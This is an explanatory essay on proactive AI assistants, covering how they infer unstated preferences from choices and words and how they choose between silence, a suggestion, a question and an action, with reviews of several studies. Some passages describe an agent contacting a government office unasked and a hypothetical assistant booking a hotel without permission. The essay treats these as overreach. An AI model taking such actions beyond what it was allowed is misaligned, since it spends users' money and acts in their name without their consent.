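# When an AI should act on preferences a person has not expressed

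## What it means to act on an unstated preference

A proactive agent is an AI system that decides whether to offer help or take an action that a person hasn't specifically requested. Several large companies announced such assistants in the autumn of 2026. These assistants read a person's mail and calendar, remember earlier conversations and keep working while the person does something else. People leave most of what they want unsaid, so a proactive agent has to guess.

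An assistant with access to a traveller's calendar and inbox finds a three-day conference in Lisbon next month and a flight confirmation, but nothing from a hotel. It predicts that the traveller wants a room, and uses past trips to predict what kind. This is a predicted preference because the traveller has said nothing about hotels. The assistant can stay silent, suggest a few hotels in a morning summary that the traveller is free to ignore, ask whether the traveller needs a room, or act by booking one on the traveller's card.

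Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the same four responses in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of research on such systems, though they call suggesting "assist". They warn against ranking the responses by boldness. A question reduces the system's uncertainty but takes some of the person's attention. A suggestion leaves the traveller in control but steers the choice towards the options listed. Booking saves the most effort, and it raises questions about permission, whether the booking can be undone and who is responsible for it. Silence keeps options open, since the assistant can go on watching and speak later.

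An AI can also act without saying anything. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preparing, suggesting and executing. An agent that prepares gathers material without showing it to anyone. For example, an assistant could compare Lisbon hotels overnight and keep the results in case the traveller asks. The traveller would notice nothing, but the assistant would have read private mail and used computing time.

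### Proactive relative to what?

Tang and colleagues define a proactive intervention relative to the current instruction, by which they mean the person's explicit request or a rule the person set up earlier. Anything the system does other than stay silent counts as proactive if it meets four conditions:

1. The system itself introduces something that the instruction does not entail. This can be an opportunity to help, a moment to step in, a subgoal, an attempt to gather information or a commitment to some outside action.
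2. The system had a real alternative, such as silence or simply completing the task as specified.
3. It chose on the basis of beliefs about the person's objective, the surroundings and the consequences.
4. Its objective includes a benefit that the person would endorse, or a benefit to a task they share.

Who speaks first therefore doesn't determine whether an intervention is proactive. A timer that rings at seven does so unprompted, but it makes no decision, because the person fixed both the time and the event in advance. The same is true of a rule that sends an alert when a fare drops below some price. If the traveller writes "sort out Lisbon for me", the person has spoken first, but the request is vague. An agent that weighs booking something straight away against asking what "sort out" covers does have a decision to make, and if it asks, the question can be a proactive intervention. Tang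 and colleagues count a clarifying question only where asking changes what the system does next and no rule requires it to ask. A booking form that always demands an arrival date doesn't count, because it follows such a rule.

An AI can do impressive work without acting on an unstated preference. A system that searches years of a traveller's mail after the traveller tells it to is still reactive, however long its memory. Choosing the wording of a requested email, or the order in which to search hotel sites, is an ordinary part of carrying out a request.

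The fourth condition requires only that the assistant's objective include a benefit the person would endorse. An assistant that promoted a hotel purely because the chain paid a commission would fail it, but one that also aimed to benefit the traveller would pass. The definition identifies who took the initiative and leaves open whether taking it was a good idea.

Oh and colleagues' shorter definition is anticipatory behaviour meant to fill gaps in a person's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". This fits the calendar case well but fits "sort out Lisbon" poorly, because there the person did make a request and the difficulty is working out how much it covers.

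### Filling a gap, running ahead, starting cold

Systems go beyond their instructions to very different degrees. The smallest step is filling gaps in a request. If the traveller writes "book me a hotel for the conference" and gives no price, district or cancellation terms, the assistant has to guess some of them or ask. The traveller has already authorised a booking, so the guesses concern only its details. Many of these are implementation choices in the sense of Tang and colleagues and hardly count as initiative, though choosing a non-refundable room at twice the usual price would be harder to describe that way.

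A longer step is anticipating the next request. The traveller asks for a flight, and the assistant books it and moves on to the hotel. Meta describes its personal agent, Muse, in roughly these terms. In a company statement quoted in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026), a person shares a goal, and Muse helps to plan for it and then "advances the work on its own". In a sample conversation in *Claude Duet*, the product page for Anthropic's assistant, a café owner approves a $640 fee for a health permit. The agent pays it and adds that it has asked the county for an inspection on one of two dates. The owner didn't ask for that in the conversation. It is the obvious next step, and the owner would very probably have wanted it, but it also means the agent has contacted a government office on the owner's behalf.

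An assistant can also act when the person has made no request at all, as when it has only the calendar entry to go on. All the evidence about the person's wishes is then indirect. Ortutay gives the example of an agent that receives a message from a coworker, works out what its user might want to say and sends the reply. Oh and colleagues distinguish work triggered by an outside event, such as a new calendar entry, from work the agent finds in its own review, such as a nightly check of the month ahead. The nightly check will find more needs and use more computing, and it can reach the same Lisbon prediction without a prompt from anyone.

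There is no sharp line between these cases. Booking a hotel for a traveller who said "sort out Lisbon" could fill a gap in the request or go beyond it, depending on what the traveller meant by "sort out".

### Right, worth it, permitted

Even if an assistant is confident about which hotel a person would prefer, whether it should act depends on whether the prediction is right, whether the benefits of intervening outweigh the drawbacks, and whether the person has permitted it. Discussions of proactive assistants often treat these as one question, but they can have different answers.

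An AI that acts on an unstated preference may guess wrong. A traveller to Lisbon, for example, may not need a hotel because they are staying with a sister. Some of the earliest evidence on how hard such guesses are comes from Microsoft Research, where a team began work in 1993 on inferring what users of office software needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), which dates from 1998, describes studies in which people worked through spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The subjects believed that the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were typically unsure, and sometimes they understood a goal only after a period of confusion.

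Subjects examined even the experts' bad advice carefully, and often began to try the features it described. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice. With practice they grew more conservative and learned to phrase advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x"). In the Lisbon example, a traveller's click on a suggested hotel likewise doesn't show that they wanted a hotel before they saw the suggestion.

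Even when an assistant correctly predicts that the traveller needs a hotel room, stepping in may be a mistake. It may interrupt a meeting, offer three bad hotels, or speak up a week before the conference announces its discounted rate. Tang and colleagues state formally that, with the same probability of a need, weak content or a high risk of error can make a worthwhile intervention harmful. To decide whether to step in, the assistant therefore needs to estimate much more than the probability that the traveller needs a room.

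Permission is also separate from preference. The traveller may want exactly the room the assistant has found but never have allowed it to spend money. In Tang and colleagues' model, the system doesn't infer permission. A ledger records which actions the person has permitted, on what, for what purpose and until when, and only a verified grant, change or withdrawal of consent can alter it. If a traveller accepts every hotel suggestion for a year, the system learns a lot about their taste, but the ledger doesn't change. Booking a room without permission would still be overreach, however good the room. An action can also be permitted but go against the person's preference. A traveller who has told the assistant to book hotels for every work trip has permitted the Lisbon booking, but it is still a mistake if they would rather stay in their sister's spare room.

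People also seem to react to these failures separately. Oh and colleagues gave 30 participants scenarios and found that trust dropped sharply after an agent just once went further, or stopped sooner, than the participant preferred, even when its work was correct. Trust did not always recover when the agent returned to the preferred behaviour. The study was small, and participants judged scenarios with none of their own money at stake, so it is better evidence that the distinction matters to people than of how much it matters.

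### From the paperclip to the always-on assistant

The Microsoft research led to the first anticipatory assistant that most people encountered. The Lumière prototype tracked events in a specially built version of Excel, interpreted them as behaviour such as "menu surfing", and used a Bayesian model to estimate the probability that the person might need particular kinds of help. A sudden pause after a burst of activity made it likelier that the person would welcome help, although the model allowed for distraction too. When the likelihood passed a threshold, a small window opened with advice, then closed with an apology if the person ignored it. People could adjust the threshold with a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more".

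In January 1997 Microsoft shipped the Office Assistant, an animated character that grew out of this work and was best known as the paperclip Clippy. Horvitz, one of the project's researchers, writes in *Lumiere Project* that the product used the Bayesian models only when a person came to it for help. The Office team used a fairly simple set of rules to decide when the character should appear unasked, and the researchers had feared that these rules would distract people. Clippy became a byword for unwelcome assistance. If Horvitz is right, its reputation is poor evidence against inferring needs from behaviour, because the interruptions were not based on that inference. But Horvitz has an interest in defending the project, and nobody can say whether the slider and the quieter window would have made Clippy more welcome.

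Most of the products that followed needed less attention. Google Now, launched in 2012, put cards on a phone's screen showing the traffic on the way to the next appointment or the status of an upcoming flight. Siri and Alexa mainly responded to commands. Text completion predicted only a few words at a time. Gmail's Smart Compose, launched in 2018, shows a likely ending for a sentence in grey, which the writer can accept with a keystroke or ignore by typing on. None of these products went far beyond making suggestions, so a wrong guess seemed to waste no more than a glance.

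Chatbots at first only responded to prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (September 2025) introduced a feature that researched topics unprompted, drawing on a person's chats, feedback and connected calendar. OpenAI argued that a chatbot that only answers is "limited by what you know to ask for". Platformer saw a demonstration in which Pulse proposed sightseeing for an upcoming trip to Arizona. This is like the Lisbon case, except that Pulse only made a suggestion. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) mentioned Clippy and noted that some users already found ChatGPT's persistent memory intrusive.

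The assistants of autumn 2026 can also carry out tasks. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, OpenAI's dots followed three weeks later, and in October Anthropic opened a waiting list for Duet, which CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* described as a competitor to both. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler regards proactivity as the main difference from Siri and Alexa. Siegler (2026) argues in *Profoundly Proactive* that people who can ask for anything may be overwhelmed and ask for nothing, and that an assistant that acts first helps them get started. Siegler, an enthusiast who uses several of these products, also expects people to switch off an assistant that pesters them or makes "creepy" use of what it knows.

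The ambition goes back at least to Horvitz (1999), who recommended that such software remember recent interactions and keep learning by observation. Systems can now remember, see and do much more. Lumière kept a profile of each user's expertise but otherwise relied on recent actions, and its designers let each observation lose weight as time passed or further actions followed. Duet starts with the memory a person has already built up in Anthropic's chatbot. Lumière could detect open menus and selected cells, but its designers largely left aside what the documents meant. A language model can read a flight confirmation and detect that there is no matching hotel booking. Newer assistants can also connect to many other sources of information. In *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, Albergotti (2026) likens Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can connect to and control a person's email, calendar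 or health information. Anthropic advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins for Duet.

The ability to act matters most because it increases the harm a mistake can do. The paperclip's bad tips wasted time. Muse, in Meta's words, can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for its user. If it wrongly predicts that the user wants a hotel room and makes a non-refundable booking, the user still has to pay for it.

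### Which preference is the system predicting?

The word "wants" is ambiguous when we say that the assistant predicts what the traveller wants, and a long memory makes the ambiguity harder to ignore. A stated preference is what a person says they want, as when the traveller tells the assistant to keep hotel costs down. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want, and on the last five trips this traveller picked an expensive hotel next to the venue. An endorsed preference is what the person would stand by after reflection, which may match neither. The traveller might decide to pay more for a quiet room but not for a short walk to the venue. An assistant that followed the instruction would book somewhere cheap, while one that followed the booking history would choose the expensive hotel again.

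## How a system infers what a person wants from choices and words

To weigh the traveller's instruction to keep costs down against the five expensive bookings, the assistant needs a way to use each to predict what the traveller wants.

The usual method combines a record of what the person did, ideally including the options they passed over, with a model of how someone with given preferences would choose. The system uses the model to calculate how likely the record would be under each set of preferences the person might have, and from that, how likely each set of preferences is.

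### From a record to a probability

The most common choice model in AI research allows for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of the idea that AI systems should simply satisfy preferences:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here c is one of the options, and P(c) is the probability that the person picks it. U(c) is the option's utility, a number for how much the person values what they get. E stands for expected value. Nobody can be sure how a hotel will turn out, so the formula averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the system gets the actual probabilities by calculating the right-hand side for every option and dividing each result by the total. Because exp is the exponential function, each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds of a choice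 by the same factor.

The remaining symbol, β (beta), sets how reliably the person picks what they value more. Suppose a room near the venue is worth 2 to the traveller and a room across town is worth 1. The traveller picks the nearer room 50% of the time if β is 0, 73% if β is 1, and 95% if β is 3.

To infer a preference from choices, suppose that someone who cares about location would pick the venue hotel on 80% of trips, and someone who doesn't care would pick it on 50%. The probability of picking it five times in a row is about 0.33 for the first kind of traveller and 0.03 for the second. After seeing five such bookings, an assistant that began by treating the two kinds as equally likely should be about 91% confident that the traveller cares about location. It should be much less confident if an employer reserved the rooms, because the traveller may not have had a choice.

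Researchers have extended the formula to words by treating what a person says as a choice among the things they could have said. A traveller who writes "somewhere quiet" could have written "somewhere central", so the system can learn from the wording as it does from other choices.

The formula has two weaknesses that matter for assistants. β and utility appear only as a product, so a careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one can make the same choices. The formula also treats mistakes as random, whereas people's mistakes follow patterns. If a booking site always lists the venue hotel first and the traveller tends to pick the top result, the system will mistake the effect of the list order for a preference for that hotel.

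### What nine lunches out of ten cannot settle

Someone orders the same lunch on nine days out of ten. They may like it, or they may order it out of habit and would welcome a change. Suppose that under either explanation, they would order it with probability 0.9 on any given day. The chance of seeing exactly nine usual lunches in ten days is then about 39% in both cases. An assistant that started out considering the two explanations equally likely should still do so, and observing more lunches wouldn't change that.

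This assistant can predict tomorrow's order very well, but not whether the person would be pleased by a different suggestion, which a proactive agent needs to predict. The habit isn't necessarily foolish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research that explains habits as a way to avoid demanding planning when time is short.

The same choices also fit a person who reliably picks what they like least, because reversing the sign of β and of every utility leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favoring simpler explanations can't rule this out. The system therefore needs some assumption about how people choose that doesn't come from the data.

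To separate liking from habit, the assistant needs an observation that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose it suggests a different dish, which someone who likes the usual lunch would accept 10% of the time and someone stuck in a habit would accept 60% of the time. If the person accepts, the probability of habit rises from 50% to 86%, and if they refuse, the probability of liking rises from 50% to 69%. An assistant that never makes suggestions can't get this evidence, though a suggestion may also change what the person wants. Data from other people can also help. If most people who eat the same thing every day welcome a change, the assistant should start with a probability of habit above 50%.

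### Two months of phone records

*PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference on about 20,000 real records of how 91 people used their Android phones over two months. Each record includes what the person set out to do, the time, their situation, the steps they took in the app and what was on the screen. The first 80% of each person's records served as history, and the test cases came from the rest.

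The researchers sorted what people did into one-off events, preferences and routines. They compared each later record with the most similar earlier ones, measuring how similar these were and how tightly they clustered around particular hours and situations. Someone who always shops in the same app, but at no fixed time, has a preference. An assistant can use this to fill in a request that doesn't name the app. Someone who checks the weather at seven every morning has a routine, which an assistant could offer to carry out without a request. Human annotators checked the candidates against each person's history and kept 775 preferences and 215 routines. For most people, most actions were one-off, and some people had no identifiable routine.

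The first test removed the recoverable details from people's requests. AI agents still chose the right type of action almost as often, but a score that penalises early wrong steps most heavily fell by roughly 45%. For example, they would open the wrong app, and the rest of the task would then go wrong. A memory system built by Lyu and colleagues, which groups similar past actions and keeps a typical example of each group, raised one model's score from 26.6 to 42.3, compared with 35.4 for simply looking up similar past records.

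Acting without any request was much harder. The second test mixed the routines with 100 moments when the person needed no help. Four of the six models made a suggestion in at least 94 of those moments, and GPT-5.1 did so in 62. With the new memory, GPT-5.1's false alarms fell to 49%, and it made a suggestion in 81% of the moments when a routine was due. But another language model judged that the content of its suggestions matched what the person wanted only 36% of the time.

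Long records are therefore already useful for completing a request, but they are a much weaker reason to make a suggestion unprompted. The second test may also be too generous, because it counts a suggestion as right if it matches what the person regularly does. About 15% of the routines were sign-ins to apps. Some people may be glad of help with those, while others might prefer to stop signing in. As with the lunches, the phone records don't show which.

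### Showing against telling

An assistant can learn what a person wants from their choices or from what they tell it, and it isn't obvious which will work better. Words can in principle be as precise as the person likes, while a short list of choices always fits several different preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two directly, with money at stake.

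The subjects, adults in the United States, first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries that differed in their possible payouts and the odds of each. With those choices still in view, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose lotteries for them. They also decided whether an agent acting for them should get their instructions or their list of choices. Finally, they made 13 similar new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents. Of the 296 people who finished, the researchers dropped six whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into them, leaving 267.

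For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the person's first 13 choices and another saw only their written instructions. The copy with the choices matched 74% of new decisions, and the copy with the instructions matched 71%. A copy with no information about the person matched 65%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from what the model already knew about how people choose. Seeing the choices added nine percentage points, and seeing the instructions added six.

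The noisy-choice formula did as well as the language model. Ellis and Huang fitted a version with a term for risk aversion to each person's 13 choices, and it matched 75% of the new decisions. The two methods made the same prediction 80% of the time.

The instructions did worse because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from the same 13 choices, an agent working from that description matched 73%, so a written description could convey nearly all the information. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546.

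The gap was largest for people whose choices broke the standard theory of rational choice. Many people take a sure sum over an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. Under the standard theory, the preference shouldn't flip, because the second pair only divides all the chances by four. Among people who showed no such reversals, choices and instructions worked about equally well. With each additional reversal, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices. People whose attitude to risk shifts with the odds have more to explain than people who can state a simple rule.

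An agent that learned from people's choices was more accurate for 46% of them, one that learned from their instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were bad at predicting which agent would be more accurate for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which could easily be due to chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do better, so the problem was their expectations. If an assistant lets users decide whether it learns from their past choices or their instructions, many will pick the less accurate option.

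The main results held up when the researchers replaced Claude with GPT-5.4. When one agent got both kinds of evidence and they conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Two assistants with the same data about a traveller might therefore book different hotels.

This is good evidence that people struggle to describe their preferences. It is weaker evidence that assistants should trust behaviour, because the agents' task was to predict more choices of the same kind, which favours past choices. The choices were also about lotteries, which don't draw people in the way a video feed does. The number of choices needed may also be misleading. Two were enough to equal the written instructions, but only if they came from the harder or more revealing questions. Two easy ones got the agent to just 68%. An ordinary booking history contains whatever choices happened to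 come up, and many will be easy.

Other studies also find that people describe their own preferences inaccurately. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 office workers made a total of 750 comparisons between imaginary emails, choosing the one for which they would rather have an AI draft a reply. The effort of writing the reply predicted their choices and urgency didn't, yet on average they ranked urgency as the most important factor. A rule based on their stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3% for a rule based on their behaviour.

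Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which seems too strong, because people ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. The researchers also derived the behavioural weights from the same set of comparisons, which gives that rule an advantage. Still, an assistant that offered to draft replies whenever a message looked urgent would be following a common intuition that these people's own choices didn't support.

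How well people's stated preferences predict their choices seems to depend a lot on how the question is worded. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, and had then rated 29,347 chatbot responses. People who said they cared more about a quality didn't reliably give higher ratings to responses that scored well on a text measure meant to capture it. They did favour models that other people perceived as strong on that quality, so their answers were still informative. Response length was the strongest influence found on ratings, although the survey hadn't asked about it. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. A specific request such as "make it shorter" is much better evidence about a person's ratings than a high score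 for a general quality.

Chen and colleagues also found that a short history can reveal little about a person's preferences. People did differ in how much they liked long answers, but they had a median of only six conversations each, and estimates from two halves of one person's conversations barely agreed. Adding personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of people in general.

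### When choices mislead

At a party, a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl held salad, the guest would be more likely to want a refill. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of people who do things they don't, on reflection, want to do.

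In one model, a person scrolls through a series of posts or videos. The reflective part of the person, system 2, gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. To view each item, the person gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, the faster, impulsive part. When that happens, the person moves on to the next item whether or not system 2 wants to.

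Without system 1, the average session lasts 1/(1 − q) items. If people start wanting more, sessions get longer, and longer sessions mean happier users. System 1 adds, on average, p/(1 − p) further items after system 2 has had enough, and each of these costs W and gives nothing back. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Chance an item appeals to system 1 (p) | Chance system 2 wants more (q) | Average session | Net value to the person |
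|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 items | −4 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 items | 7 |

When a platform makes its content more compulsive, moving from the first row to the second, sessions grow by half but their value to the person falls by three quarters. If it goes on to the third row, people who foresee how the session will go stop opening the app. The last row has the same session length as the second, but the person is much better off. A system can't tell these two rows apart by session length alone, just as it couldn't use the lunch record to tell liking from habit.

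Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform in their model is designed only to improve its users' welfare, to show that the problem doesn't depend on greed. The problem applies equally to a well-meaning assistant that learns from which suggestions people open. The model is theoretical, however, and we can't estimate from it alone how often real people are in the second row.

Evidence from Twitter suggests that people engage with tweets they don't want to see, at least with politics. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the site's ranking algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, repost,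 linger and so on. The researchers then asked the users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

Users rated the algorithm's picks only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political picks 0.18 lower. The algorithm's selection was also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, so their behaviour showed a stronger preference for it than their ratings did.

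Following stated preferences had a drawback too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. A real feed might do better, since the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from. Even so, people won't always ask for something that they or anyone else would endorse on reflection.

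Some kinds of behaviour are more misleading than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts from accounts people had chosen to follow correlated with their stated values at 0.30, while posts the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15. Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well, but replies barely did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. The engagement data came from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues haven't shown that replies cause the mismatch. But the pattern is plausible, because people decide which accounts to follow, whereas they often reply to things that annoy them and may do so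 without much thought.

### Evidence of what?

Better data would fix some of these problems, but some philosophers think other problems would remain even if a system could infer revealed preferences perfectly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) grants that learning from behaviour has advantages, since the data are available and a system can respond in real time without waiting for instructions. But Gabriel also gives several reasons why behaviour is a poor target.

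Inferring preferences from a record of past behaviour has practical limits. Many different sets of preferences fit any record. A record also covers only situations the person has been in, so it may leave out emergencies, which are rare but important. A system can't tell from five conference trips what the traveller would want if they fell ill in Lisbon.

The others are moral. People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They have preferences about how other people live, and sometimes malicious ones, which an assistant has no good reason to serve just because they exist. People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone with few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. A traveller who uses a wheelchair might have stopped looking for accessible hotels after years of finding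 none, and an assistant could wrongly infer from their booking history that accessibility doesn't matter to them.

One response is to serve the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed. Gabriel thinks this removes many errors but not all, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. This approach also requires the system to correct what it observes, and somebody has to decide how.

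Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences derive from more basic values. On their account, people first judge options by separate values such as comfort, cost or loyalty to a friend, then weigh these against each other as far as they can, and only then choose. A preference is the result of this process in one situation. It is useful evidence of the person's values, but an assistant that treats it as the target will go wrong when the situation changes. For example, a traveller may pick the venue hotel for a conference because they hate being late, a reason that disappears on holiday. An assistant that had learned only "prefers hotels next to convention centres" would still book one for the holiday.

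This seems right about how preferences extend to new cases, but it may not give an assistant something better to work with, because values are harder to observe than choices. If the assistant predicts that the traveller will pick the venue hotel next month and the traveller doesn't, it can learn from the mistake. A theory that the traveller values punctuality is harder to test, and a system confident in that theory could use it to override almost anything the traveller does or says. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly guard against this by arguing that a good assistant stays uncertain about the person's values, avoids carrying preferences from one setting to another without good reason, and leaves hard choices to the person.

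### Which evidence for which decision

Past choices are the better guide for familiar, frequent decisions in which the person had real alternatives and was not distracted. Examples include choosing an aisle or window seat, an airline, or an app to order from. People may never have put these preferences into words, and mistakes are usually easy to correct. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning from preferences can work well in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning travel, because people there are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

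The best reply to the evidence from Twitter is that a system doesn't have to count every click as a choice and can give more weight to decisions that took some thought. Booking a hotel after an hour of comparison is better evidence of what a traveller wants than tapping a hotel advert on the train.

Words are better for limits, new circumstances and anything the person is trying to change. If someone decided this morning to drink less, their shopping history will still point to wine. Written instructions did worse in Ellis and Huang's experiment, but only by three points, and descriptions written by an AI nearly closed that gap. An assistant could draft such a description from the record and let the person correct it. Ellis and Huang didn't test whether people's corrections would improve the draft, but correcting one would at least be easier than writing one from scratch. Questions should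 also be concrete. "Would you pay €40 more a night to be next to the venue?" will probably get a more useful answer than "How important is location to you?"

For large or unusual decisions, a person's past choices and words are not enough. Someone choosing between a job abroad and staying near an ageing parent may have no settled preference for a system to find, and a confident prediction would be falsely precise. An assistant can help most by laying out what each option involves. The preference that matters is the one the person would endorse after thinking it over, and none of these experiments measured that directly. Milli and colleagues' tweet-by-tweet survey came closest, but answering in a few seconds leaves little time for reflection.

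The traveller's bookings are good evidence of what kind of room they like, but the instruction is better evidence of what they are now willing to pay. If their employer has just cut the travel budget, the last five trips won't reflect that.

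## Choosing between silence, a suggestion, a question and an action

Suppose the assistant estimates a 0.6 probability that the traveller wants a hotel room in Lisbon. It still has to decide whether that is high enough to justify doing anything. The usual approach, which goes back to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), is to work out the expected value of each response for the person and choose the response with the highest value.

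Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read the email a person had open and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

### The probability at which acting beats waiting

There are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or doesn't, and the person either wants the action or doesn't. Let G be how much better off the person is when the program takes a wanted action than when it does nothing. Let L be how much worse off they are when it takes an unwanted one. If p is the probability that the person wants the action, acting gains pG and loses (1 − p)L on average. It beats doing nothing when

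p > L / (L + G)

Suppose booking the room is worth +10 to the traveller if they want it and −40 if they don't. The threshold is then 40/50, or 0.8. Multiplying both numbers by the same factor doesn't change the threshold, so the units don't matter.

The threshold should change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold. The threshold is lower when the person is in a hurry, because going without help is worse then. If Lisbon's hotels are filling up and a booking today is worth 20 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 0.67.

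### Four responses to a missing hotel

The assistant can also suggest or ask. A suggestion is worth less than a wanted booking because the traveller still has to book the room, but an unwanted suggestion does little harm. Asking subtracts 3 for the attention it takes, whatever the answer, and the assistant books only if the traveller says yes. Here p is the probability that the traveller wants the particular room the assistant has found.

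| Response | If wanted | If not wanted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggest | +6 | −2 | 8p − 2 |
| Ask | +7 | −3 | 10p − 3 |
| Act | +10 | −40 | 50p − 40 |

The assistant should choose the option with the highest average value. It should stay silent when p is below 0.25, because the value of a suggestion, 8p − 2, is then negative. It should suggest when p is between 0.25 and 0.5, ask when p is between 0.5 and 0.925, and book without asking only when p is above 0.925. At p = 0.6, for example, asking is worth 3 on average and suggesting 2.8, while booking without asking loses 10.

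Being able to ask has raised the bar for acting from 0.8 to 0.925. Booking straight away saves the cost of the question, c, but risks the loss L with probability 1 − p. It is worth skipping the question only if (1 − p)L is less than c, which means

p > 1 − c/L

How much the traveller would enjoy the room doesn't affect the threshold for booking without asking, because a traveller who wants the room gets it either way. If the booking is expensive and non-refundable, and an unwanted one does 400 of harm instead of 40, the threshold rises to 1 − 3/400, or 0.9925. The boundaries at 0.25 and 0.5 don't change, so the assistant can make suggestions as freely as before, but it has to ask before nearly every booking.

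Making mistakes less harmful has the opposite effect. If the traveller could cancel the room with a tap, an unwanted booking might do only 5 units of harm, and booking would be the best response from 0.43 upwards. This assumes that the traveller has permitted the assistant to book at all, since benefits can't replace permission. LookOut reduced the harm from mistakes by doing less when it was unsure. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the person.

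The progression from silence to a suggestion, a question and then an action depends on the numbers chosen. If the penalty for asking a question is 4 instead of 3, asking is never best, and the assistant should go straight from suggesting to booking at about 0.9. If the penalty is 2, suggesting is never best.

### What waiting is worth

The table gives silence a value of zero, which is often too low. Tang and colleagues count the option to keep watching and step in later as part of the value of silence.

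Suppose the traveller has written to their sister about the spare room, and her reply tomorrow will settle the matter. An assistant that waits can book tomorrow if the traveller needs a room and do nothing otherwise. With p at 0.6, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, compared with 3 for asking today. Waiting is better unless a day's delay reduces its value by more than 3, perhaps because prices are rising. An assistant that valued silence at zero would interrupt the traveller today with a question that the sister's reply would have answered.

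Waiting can also help when the assistant has nothing more to learn about what the person needs. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on a message before they turned to the calendar, and found that they took longer with longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used this finding to delay its offers until the person had probably finished reading.

### What a question is worth

A question's information value is the expected value of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best decision without it. At 0.6, the assistant's best option without asking is a suggestion, worth 2.8. With a reliable answer, it can expect 6. The answer is therefore worth 3.2, barely more than the 3 lost by asking.

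A question has no information value if no answer would change what the assistant does, however much the answer reveals. For example, an assistant has no reason to ask whether a traveller is giving a talk if it would suggest the same three hotels either way. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a question may have other benefits, such as politeness.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied this idea to language models. Their method, REVOIR, has a model write down several guesses about what the person wants and give each a weight. The model then simulates how the person might answer a question and estimates how much the answer would improve its action. It asks only if it expects a better result from asking than from acting now, after allowing for the drawbacks of asking.

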